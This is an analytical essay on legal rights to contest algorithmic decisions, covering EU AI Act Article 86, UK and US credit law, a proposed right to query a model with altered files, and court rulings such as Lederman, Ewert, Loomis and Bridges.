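Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person a direct right to ask the organisation that made a decision with a high-risk system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers cases where a human, such as a loan officer, makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't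 already provide the same right, and it doesn't mention error rates, similar cases or alternative models.

The postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 affects these articles differently. Under the amended *Article 113*, it covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Articles 11, 13 and 15. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites unfinished national supervision and the missing standards as reasons for the delay. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, calls the delay the most important practical change.

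Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so it appears to have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. A bank could object that the rules classifying credit scoring as high-risk are postponed until December 2027, so there is not yet a high-risk system for an applicant to ask about. The applicant can answer that Article 86 identifies the systems by a list in the Act's annex, which includes credit scoring. Both arguments are reasonable. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system is assessing them is certainly postponed, so some people who may already have a right to an explanation won't know to ask for one.

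According to its recitals, the Omnibus also allows more organisations, including those that only use a high-risk system, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. A bank can therefore assemble a fairness set more easily, but a refused applicant gains no right to the results. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the changes simplify documentation for small and medium-sized companies, so an authority that investigates a small lender may find less documentation. The Omnibus does not amend the GDPR, and the applicant's rights of access and correction are unchanged.

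### Britain and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR's right of access when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. The strict limits now apply only to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An organisation needs no special permission to make other significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, but it must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. A British applicant can therefore submit her contract, but the new articles include nothing about the evidence behind the model.

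American credit law mainly gives refused applicants rights to the reasons for the decision and the records behind it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant to the specific reasons for a refusal, such as too little time in her current job. The Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a free copy of any credit report the lender relied on and lets her dispute entries she thinks are wrong. The credit bureau must then investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete what it can't verify.

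This system works well for finding somebody else's debt in an applicant's file but, as Stewart observes, it gives her no way to test the lender's result. Her right to dispute an entry also covers only the accuracy of the records, so a bureau has nothing to investigate if she accepts every entry but objects to the estimate.

Some states have gone further. California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for software that replaces human decision-making in areas such as jobs, housing and lending, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. People can ask how the software processed their information and what result it produced, although businesses may withhold trade secrets. The state's privacy law exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy law, so a rejected job applicant will probably learn more through these rules than a rejected borrower.

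Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required an organisation to give the main reasons for an adverse decision, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed the law in 2025 before those duties took effect, so anyone relying on it should check the version now in force. Even the original text gave people no right to learn how a comparably good model would have decided.

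### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes a new right, counterfactual interrogation, under which the refused person chooses the changes and sees what the system does with them. Counterfactual explanations, by contrast, come from the organisation. The procedure would work as follows:

1. The organisation tells the person that an algorithm contributed materially to an adverse decision. She has 30 days to ask for access.
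2. She submits up to 50 altered versions of her file to a test copy of the system. It must be the version that decided her case. If the organisation has not kept that version, the presumption is in her favour.
3. For each version she receives the score, a confidence interval and the percentile, but no details of the model's internal workings.
4. She has grounds for an appeal if a change that should not matter reverses the decision or moves her by more than 15 percentile points. Smaller shifts can count near the threshold, or when several fit a known pattern of discrimination.
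5. The organisation must justify the difference to an independent adjudicator.

In Stewart's example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would have to explain why the year matters, although the result doesn't prove that she should get an interview.

Huang and Grote support a similar right, under which the person chooses a limited number of queries. They worry more about whether people would know what to ask. Somebody with an unexplained headache knows more about his own life than any doctor, but may not realise which part of it is relevant. The case workers they recommend could help people choose their queries, either by testing the most plausible suspicions first or by spreading the queries across different kinds of feature.

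The value of a right to query the model depends on the complaint. Someone with a wrong entry can enter the correct value and see whether the decision changes, which is what she has to show. Someone who suspects discrimination can change the sex or ethnicity entered and compare the results. With 50 queries, she could test every combination of changes to five yes-or-no features (31), but not to six (63). A self-employed applicant who argues that her score is unreliable would gain less. She might find that the bank would have approved her with 14 months in her current work, but querying one model wouldn't show how other models would have decided, and the model will return a score however few similar borrowers were in its training data. A confidence interval for her score would be more useful to her than the queries, if the bank calculates it properly.

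Step 4 also needs a correction for repeated attempts. Stewart estimates that about 8% of altered files would move a person by 20 percentile points or more. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten changes has a 57% chance of at least one shift that large, and someone who tries 50 is almost certain to get one. Even more attempts would reach the 15-point limit. A regulator could avoid this by fixing a short list of changes in advance or requiring larger shifts from people who make more attempts.

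### Secrets, gaming and cost

A company may object that 50 queries would reveal its model. Stewart answers that a typical system has 10 to 50 features, so 50 queries would explore less than 1% of the possible inputs. That argument works well for a complicated model but poorly for a simple scorecard. If a bank adds up 20 weighted numerical features, 21 well-chosen queries with exact scores are enough to work out every weight. The bank could protect itself by rounding the scores or disclosing only whether each altered file would pass. Huang and Grote add that answers can leak sensitive information about other people, which is another reason to limit the number of queries.

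Applicants might also use the evidence to deceive the system next time. Stewart replies that civil rights groups have sent matched pairs of testers to landlords since 1968 without helping people cheat, and that someone who wants fair treatment has little reason to lie. The comparison is imperfect. A tester learns whether a landlord discriminates, but a borrower who learns that 14 months in her current work would have been enough knows what to write on the next form. Lenders can reduce this risk by verifying the entries that affect the decision. Huang and Grote are more concerned that people who are already well off would be better at using what they learn.

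Stewart proposes a further limit of ten queries a month across all of a person's applications. If the 30-day period covers the testing, nobody could use all 50 queries. For fraud detection, where a tester may be trying to avoid detection, Stewart would give access only to licensed representatives. Companies could also cheat by programming the test copy to behave better than the real system, as car makers did in emissions tests, so regulators would have to make unannounced checks.

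Stewart uses existing rights to estimate the cost of a right to test. Americans file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, equal to 4% of the 200 million people who use credit, and each costs $5 to $10 to handle. Answering a GDPR request costs 15 to 50 euros. These figures probably understate the cost of a right to test, because refused applicants are more likely to complain than credit users in general, and keeping every old model in working order and paying an adjudicator costs more than looking up a record. Case workers would add further costs.

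Producing evidence about model instability could take fewer resources than it seems. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that a bank would have to train many models that all meet its standards. But it would need to do this only once for each version of its system, and could then run every applicant's file through all of them automatically. They add that if an organisation lacks the resources to support challenges, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all.

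### Do people with evidence win?

Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, in areas such as jobs, housing, credit, benefits and criminal justice. The disputes took place in 19 countries, and 120 of them had ended.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 93% | 31 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% | 17 |

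Challengers who received evidence succeeded more often than those who didn't, and the difference is far too large to be chance. The open cases can't reverse it. Even if every open case without evidence succeeded and every open case with evidence failed, the success rates would be 64% without evidence and 72% with it. Explanations seemed to make no difference. Four challengers received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

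The figures depend on how Stewart coded the cases. Stewart coded them all alone and, on recoding 50 of them two weeks later, reached the same answer about access in 47. That shows the coding was consistent, but not that anyone else would agree with it. The rule for doubtful cases is a bigger problem. Stewart recorded partial access if the challenger could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if the claim stayed general. Vague complaints are also more likely to fail, so part of the difference follows from the way Stewart defined access.

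"Success" includes settlements of at least $50,000, court orders and findings by regulators, as well as reversed decisions. Amazon's abandonment of a hiring tool in 2018 after an internal audit is also counted, although the study was supposed to include only challenges brought by affected people or their representatives. An applicant therefore can't conclude from the 93% that evidence would get her a loan.

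The cases also differ in ways unrelated to evidence. Of the ten challenges that failed without access, at least three involved drivers for ride-hailing companies and, according to the notes, failed because of arbitration clauses, which keep disputes out of court. Government agencies had access in all 34 of their resolved cases, but they also have investigators and legal powers, and can choose whom to pursue. Even among private lawyers and people who represented themselves, 17 of 23 succeeded with access and 1 of 9 without, but those with access may have had better cases.

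Stewart acknowledges that the pattern almost certainly reflects selection. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they can't prove, people drop cases when the evidence turns out to be weak, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks strong. A company may also settle to keep damaging documents private. The study's counts are also inconsistent. One table lists 13 resolved cases without access instead of 11, and a dispute about LinkedIn's salary estimates is described as a failure with access in the text but as a failure without access in the case list.

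Stewart says the study shows where challenges fail, and its evidence moderately supports that claim. It does not show how many of the ten challengers who lost would have won with better evidence. Access alone was also not enough, since all six challenges to online platforms failed despite full access, which Stewart attributes to a law that shields platforms from liability.

### Appeals for individuals or audits for everyone

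Some critics doubt that individual challenges are the right remedy, even when people have the evidence. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay on automated grading and benefits, argues that wealthier and better-informed people are more likely to appeal, whether or not the machine was wrong about them. Reviewers will then correct some mistakes, mostly for people who are already better off, and make new ones by overturning correct decisions. The essay proposes instead that everyone have a right to a well-calibrated system, enforced through mandatory audits or an ombudsman.

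In an invented example, a bank wrongly refuses loans to 200 people, half of them well off and half poor. Forty of the well-off people and ten of the poor people appeal, and all 50 succeed. The number of wrong refusals falls to 150, but poor people now make up 60% of those still wrongly refused. If 60 well-off people whom the bank rightly refused also appeal and get loans, the total number of mistakes rises to 210.

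The poor are no worse off in the first part of the example, because a loan to one borrower doesn't take a loan from another. But if a well-off student successfully appeals an exam grade and takes the last place on a university course, someone who didn't appeal loses that place. The essay's argument is therefore much stronger for exam grades than for loans.

The essay also cites research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that adding human review to a simple statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes. Its main example suggests the opposite. Michigan's MiDAS system flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and about 85% of the flags were wrong. When people worked with the system, about 44% were wrong, which is still a very high error rate. Reviewers may also do better in fraud cases than in forecasting, because a claimant's old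 payslips can show what happened.

An audit could have exposed the errors in MiDAS sooner than thousands of separate appeals. But roughly 34,000 of its flags were wrong, and each person wrongly flagged needed an individual decision to clear their name and recover any penalty. Audits are also weakest for people who resemble few others, such as the recently self-employed, though a person in that position might be able to show a mistake with a contract and a set of accounts.

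Supporters of an individual right also appeal to the rule of law, under which people should be able to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. Huang and Grote argue that relying only on outside institutions to check automated decision systems gives the individual no role. This argument doesn't depend on whether appeals reduce total mistakes, so the essay's evidence about error rates can't refute it. The argument does make it more important that poor people can use the right as easily as rich people.

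Stewart proposes running a standard set of tests automatically for anyone who asks, writing the results in plain language and paying for expert help from public funds. People would still have to ask for the tests, however. A bank that already calculates conflict ratios could avoid this by sending every refusal with a ratio above 0.30 to a reviewer, whether or not the applicant complains. An auditor could then compare how often reviewers reverse decisions for different groups. A high rate among the recently self-employed would suggest a problem with the model itself.

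## How courts and tribunals have ruled on technical objections

A court that accepts that a system is flawed must still decide on a remedy. It can reverse the decision about the person who complained, or order the organisation to test, fix or stop using the tool. Judges have seldom done both. Most of the rulings concern public bodies, which owe people duties that private banks do not.

### A score that fell from 14 to 1

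A New York trial court, the Supreme Court in Albany County, cancelled a teacher's rating in *Matter of Lederman v King* (2016) because the state could not justify it. Sheri Lederman had taught in the Great Neck schools since 1997. For the 2012–13 school year, the state gave her 14 points out of 20 for her pupils' progress, a rating of "Effective". A year later it gave her 1 point, a rating of "Ineffective".

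The points came from a growth model, which predicts each pupil's test result from the results of similar pupils. A teacher scores well if her pupils beat the predictions. Lederman's pupils had much the same results in both years. In the first year, 68.75% met the state standard in English and in maths. In the second, 61.1% met it in English and 72.2% in maths, when the state average was 31%. Those percentages fit classes of 16 and 18, in which one pupil changes the figure by about 6 percentage points.

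Lederman's experts argued that the model could not reward teachers of very strong pupils. It predicted that one child with a top maths score of 394 would score 399 the next year. The child answered 64 of 66 questions correctly and scored 377, for which Lederman received 27 points out of 100. The experts also objected that the state had decided in advance to rate 7% of teachers "Ineffective", however much pupils improved.

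The state's defence was stronger than the result suggests. It showed that 26 of Lederman's 32 students had done worse than similar students elsewhere. If each student had an even chance of doing worse, a result at least this bad would occur by luck in about one in 3,700 classes. That figure assumes that students' results are independent, but classmates can share a bad year. The state had also rated 85 of the 100 teachers with students most like hers "Effective" or better and 3 "Ineffective", compared with 84% and 7% of all teachers. This is evidence against a general bias in favour of teachers with weaker students.

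None of this explained why Lederman's score fell 13 points in one year. She had to prove that the score was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that it had no sound basis in reason or the facts, and the court held that she had. It relied on the unexplained drop, her small class, the evidence of bias and, "most tellingly", the fixed percentages. It found the state's comparison with 100 teachers too limited to analyse.

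The fixed percentages are a weak reason to cancel one teacher's score, because they applied to everyone. The swing in her scores is a stronger reason, because if her teaching had not changed, at least one of the two scores measured it poorly. Her return to "Effective" the following year suggests that the score of 1 was the wrong one. The court did not rule on the growth model itself, because the state had already suspended its use in employment decisions and created an appeal process, and the judge considered that part of the case moot.

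### Care budgets built on bad records

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho considered an objection to the data behind software that set yearly care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. The software started everyone at the same fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer on a form. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75, fell by $3,190.68 because of her age and rose by $8,881.87 because of her living situation, before further adjustments.

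The state started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong and could not match another 643 to anyone in its systems. One record gave a person a budget of $24 million. The state's statistical program could use only 733 records. The court put the loss at 66%, which matches these figures only if the first 1,300 are left out of the starting total. Measured against all 3,512 records, the loss was 79%.

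The state answered that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. The judge replied that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and poor quality control. The judge was right, because a large sample does not help if the missing records differ from the rest. The state's own analyst had found that one region was substantially under-represented after a change in its record-keeping.

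State officials estimated that the software gave 10% to 15% of people (360 to 540) too little. They pointed out that the average person spent less than the budget allowed. "But averages do not negate specifics", the judge wrote. The state had never counted how many people received too little, and it had not recalculated the formula every year, as it knew it should. When staff still reviewed budgets on request, they raised 62% of those they reviewed. The people who asked for a review probably had the best reasons to, so 62% overstates how often the software was wrong overall.

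The legal test came from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 US Supreme Court decision about due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. A judge weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk that the procedure will take it away by mistake, and what better safeguards would cost the government. Applying this test, the Idaho court held that an unreliable tool with a weak appeal process violated due process.

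The court ordered the state to work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly, adding that it was not "requiring perfection". It did not set anyone's correct budget. To help individuals, it also ordered the state to give reasons when it rejected an appeal, define the "health and safety" standard used to decide appeals, and make sure everyone had a competent helper. The state also had to let people use their own assessment booklets as evidence, which it had refused to do because a publisher held the copyright. An earlier order had restored the claimants' old budgets until the state could explain its cuts properly.

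The repairs took far longer than the ruling implied. A later settlement, which the US District Court for the District of Idaho considered in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, provided for an outside consultant to help design a new tool, perhaps over two years. In 2023 the two sides returned to court over a different assessment. Lutz (2023) reports in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* that a judge told the state to either disclose the assessment's manual to people who appealed their budgets or find another supplier.

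### Risk tools never checked on Indigenous prisoners

The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), considered five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences when he first complained about the tools in 2000. The prison service told him that it knew of no research validating them for Indigenous prisoners. It said it would get an independent opinion but never did. Meanwhile, its staff used the results to help decide his security level, his requests for escorted leave and whether to recommend parole.

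Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the difference was slight or serious. Ewert based three claims on this evidence.

| Claim | What Ewert had to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the law on prisoners' information | The service had not taken "all reasonable steps" to make it accurate | Won |
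| Arbitrary interference with his liberty | Using the tools had no rational connection to predicting risk | Lost |
| Unequal treatment | The tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher treatment | Lost |

A lower court had rejected the claim about accuracy because Ewert had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results. The Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test because the law concerned what the service had done to check its information. In practice, Ewert needed only to show a reason to doubt the tools' accuracy. His other claims required him to show how the tools affected Indigenous prisoners, and nobody had done the research needed to show that.

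The government argued that a risk score cannot be "accurate", since it only predicts more or less strongly. The majority replied that the service must then take steps to rely on strong predictors. Two judges disagreed with the majority. They thought the law covered facts such as a prisoner's age and criminal record, so the service only had to record test scores correctly.

The majority held that if the service wanted to keep using the tools, it had to research whether and how far they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to change how it used the tools or stop using them. In its plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), the court goes further and says that the authorities must show the tools are effective for Indigenous prisoners. The judgment itself requires research, which could also show that the tools are ineffective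 for them.

The majority said expressly that its ruling changed none of the decisions about Ewert, and that he could challenge each one separately. After 18 years of complaints, he had established that the prison service should have checked its tools, but he still had to show that any particular decision was unlawful.

### Scores that nobody could check

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss a due process claim by teachers who could lose their jobs over scores that neither they nor their employer could reproduce. A private company, SAS, calculated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results and kept its method secret.

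The school district admitted that it did not verify the scores and that teachers would be unable to replicate their own. The teachers' expert could not replicate the scores either, despite having far more access to the computer code than any teacher. Because the software compared teachers with one another, one wrong score could affect all the others. The district told teachers that it would not correct an individual score because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's results.

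The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after drug tests. An appeal court overturned the dismissals because the laboratory's samples no longer existed and the controllers could not have them retested. The Houston teachers were in a similar position. The judge held that SAS could keep its secrets, but that a public employer could not then use the scores for decisions of this importance.

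The judge used "accuracy" to mean only that the company had applied its own formula correctly to the right data. The teachers claimed separately that the formula was a poor measure of good teaching, arguing that the scores were biased, volatile and "highly variable on the basis of which models or tests are used". The judge accepted these criticisms for the sake of argument but still dismissed the claim, because the constitution requires only a rational link between a policy and its aim, and so allows governments to use "blunt tools".

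The judge also cited *Trout v. Knox County Board of Education*, a 2016 case about a similar model in Tennessee. The court in that case had approved the use of results at a 68% confidence level, reasoning that 68% must be good enough because civil courts decide cases on a 51% likelihood. This confuses a confidence level, which describes how often a method is right over many uses, with a standard of proof, which concerns how likely a particular claim is to be true.

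Houston's school district divided each teacher's score by its standard error and rated anyone below −1 as "below" average and anyone below −2 as "well below". Suppose 900 of 1,000 teachers are exactly average and the other 100 are weak, with a typical result of −2. About 84 of the weak teachers will fall below −1, but so will about 143 of the average ones, by chance alone. Only 37% of the teachers with a poor rating are then weak, although the cut-off corresponds to a 68% confidence level.

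The two sides settled in October 2017, as Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, so the case never reached a final judgment on the scores. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the national teachers' union AFT.

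Eric Loomis made a similar complaint about a secret formula and lost. He had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and imposed terms that included six years in prison.

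In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It noted that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as the number of his earlier arrests, and could argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. Checking the answers would help someone whose file contained an error, but it would not reveal whether the company had weighted the answers sensibly, which was what Loomis wanted to know.

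His expert also pointed out that the sentencing judge did not know which population COMPAS had compared him with. Nobody had completed a study of how well the tool worked in Wisconsin. A New York study had found its accuracy satisfactory, while a 2007 review for California's prisons had found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A later Californian study was more favourable about general reoffending, though not about violence. The Wisconsin court said that it was in no position to judge this research. It required a warning in every sentencing report that used COMPAS, which had to cover:

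- the company's refusal to disclose how the tool weighs its factors,
- the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin,
- studies that questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk,
- the need to keep checking and adjusting it as populations change.

Ewert and Loomis were both assessed with tools that nobody had validated for people like them. The Canadian court required research, while the Wisconsin court required a warning. The warning is a much weaker remedy, because judges who read it learn that the score may be unreliable but not how much weight to give it. Ewert, unlike Loomis, could rely on a law that made prison officials responsible for the accuracy of their information.

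Loomis and the Houston teachers were both scored by software protected as a trade secret. The main difference between their cases was how much the score had counted. Loomis's sentencing judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin court ruled that a score must never be the determining factor in whether someone can be safely supervised in the community. Houston's school board wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. A bank whose software refuses every applicant who scores below 0.50 is closer to the Houston case.

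### Bias that nobody had tested for

A public body can also lose a case because it never checked for bias, even if nobody has shown any bias. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled on live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with those on a police watchlist. Ed Bridges complained that police had scanned him in December 2017 and March 2018.

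He won on three grounds, which Tomlinson (2020) sets out in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*. The rules left officers too much freedom, so the interference with privacy had no proper legal basis. The police had not properly assessed the risks to people's data. They also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their actions may affect people of different races and sexes.

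The equality ground is the technical one. The Law Gazette reports that the police had not done enough to make sure the software was free of racial or gender bias. The trade publication Professional Security adds that the judges had no clear evidence that it was biased. Goulding (2021), in *Bridges v South Wales Police*, explains that the police lost anyway because a public authority cannot use a lack of evidence to show that it has met its equality duty. The manufacturer had withheld information, and nobody had tested the software properly. Goulding works for Liberty, the campaign group behind the case, but this explanation is consistent with the ruling.

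There was no decision about Bridges for the court to reverse. The court ruled that the way the police had used the software was unlawful, but it did not ban the technology. The force's deputy chief constable said that nothing in the judgment "fundamentally undermines" its use.

In Robin Pocornie's case in the Netherlands, the organisation did produce evidence. Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, took exams at home during the pandemic, monitored by Proctorio, software that uses a webcam to look for signs of cheating. It repeatedly failed to detect her face, and she ended up taking her exams with a lamp shining on it. She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that issues non-binding rulings on discrimination.

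In an interim ruling in December 2022, the Institute found that her account of what had happened, together with research showing that face detection often works less well on darker skin, was enough to suggest discrimination. Under European equality law, the university then had to prove that it had not discriminated. The supplier's assurances were not enough, and the Institute gave the university more time to provide evidence.

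The university responded with an analysis of the log data from Pocornie's exams. In October 2023, the Institute accepted that the software had not put her at a disadvantage because of her skin colour, but ruled against the university over how it had handled her complaint. The finding on the software is consistent with her having met a triggering standard, because the university then produced records that only it could obtain. The log data covered only her own exams, so they don't show how well the program detects other people with dark skin.

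### Who had to prove what

The table compares the cases by what the challenger had to show and what changed as a result.

| Case | What the challenger had to show | Her or his own decision | The tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman | The score had no sound basis | Cancelled | No ruling, because the state had suspended it |
| K.W. | Too high a risk of wrongly cutting benefits | Old budgets restored by an earlier order | State must improve and regularly test it |
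| Ewert | Prison service had not taken reasonable steps to check | Unchanged | Research needed if use continues |
| Houston | Teachers could not check their scores | No ruling | Settlement barred dismissals based on scores teachers can't test |
| Loomis | Using the score made sentencing unfair | Unchanged | Allowed, with warnings |
| Bridges | Police had not properly checked for bias | None to reverse | Unlawful as used |
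| Pocornie | Facts that suggested discrimination | Discrimination by the software not found | Unchanged |

Ewert, Bridges and the Houston teachers succeeded by showing that an organisation had not tested its tool or would not let them test it, without proving that the tool had been wrong about them. An organisation's failure of this kind is far easier to prove than a personal error, but it leads to a weaker remedy. If a court learns only that nobody checked a tool, it cannot know what the right decision would have been, so it can order testing but has little reason to reverse the original decision.

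Lederman is the exception, and few people could match her evidence. A refused borrower usually has one score and no one who has observed the behavior being scored. Lederman had two scores from the same system a year apart, similar test results in both years, a principal who had watched her teach, and several professors willing to testify.

When the data do not exist, the result depends on which side has to produce them. The lack of research helped Ewert under a statute that required the prison service to check, but he lost his constitutional claim because he had to prove the effect himself. The self-employed applicant's case also depends on who has the burden of proof, because 17 similar borrowers are too few for either side to prove its case.

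She would find it hard to use the winning arguments, because due process and the British equality duty generally bind only public bodies. The closest parallel in the EU may be Article 5 of the GDPR, which also applies to private companies. It requires personal data to be accurate and requires organisations to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase data that are not. A court would have to decide whether a score of 0.47 can be inaccurate in this sense or whether the rule covers only recorded facts, the same question that divided the Canadian judges.

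### Disagreement between equally good models

No court or tribunal in these cases accepted disagreement among comparably good models as a reason to reverse a decision. The Houston teachers came closest to making this argument when they objected that their scores depended on the choice of model, but they failed. The EU Court's 2025 judgment on credit scoring concerned what a company must explain, so it does not support the argument either. These few cases do not show that every court would reject the argument, and the Houston judge applied one of the most forgiving tests in American law.

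Lederman's success is only a partial precedent for the self-employed applicant. Lederman's scores came from one model applied to two different classes, so the swing showed that the results were unstable from year to year. The applicant's evidence would be that 62 of the bank's models produce a refusal and 38 an approval from the same file. She could cite Lederman's case to argue that an organisation must be able to explain a large and unexpected difference, but the bank could answer that most of its models produce a refusal.

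The argument would fit better under the *Mathews v. Eldridge* test, which the court applied in the Idaho case, if a public body made the decision. Under that test, a court weighs the risk that a procedure will produce a mistake, and the theorem by Freiesleben and colleagues shows that this risk is at least the claimant's conflict ratio. The court also considers the cost of a better safeguard, and a benefits agency that had trained 100 comparably good models could run her file through all of them for very little. A claimant who won on this ground could expect better testing and a proper appeal, as the Idaho court ordered. To get the benefit itself, she would still have to show that the agency's answer was wrong.
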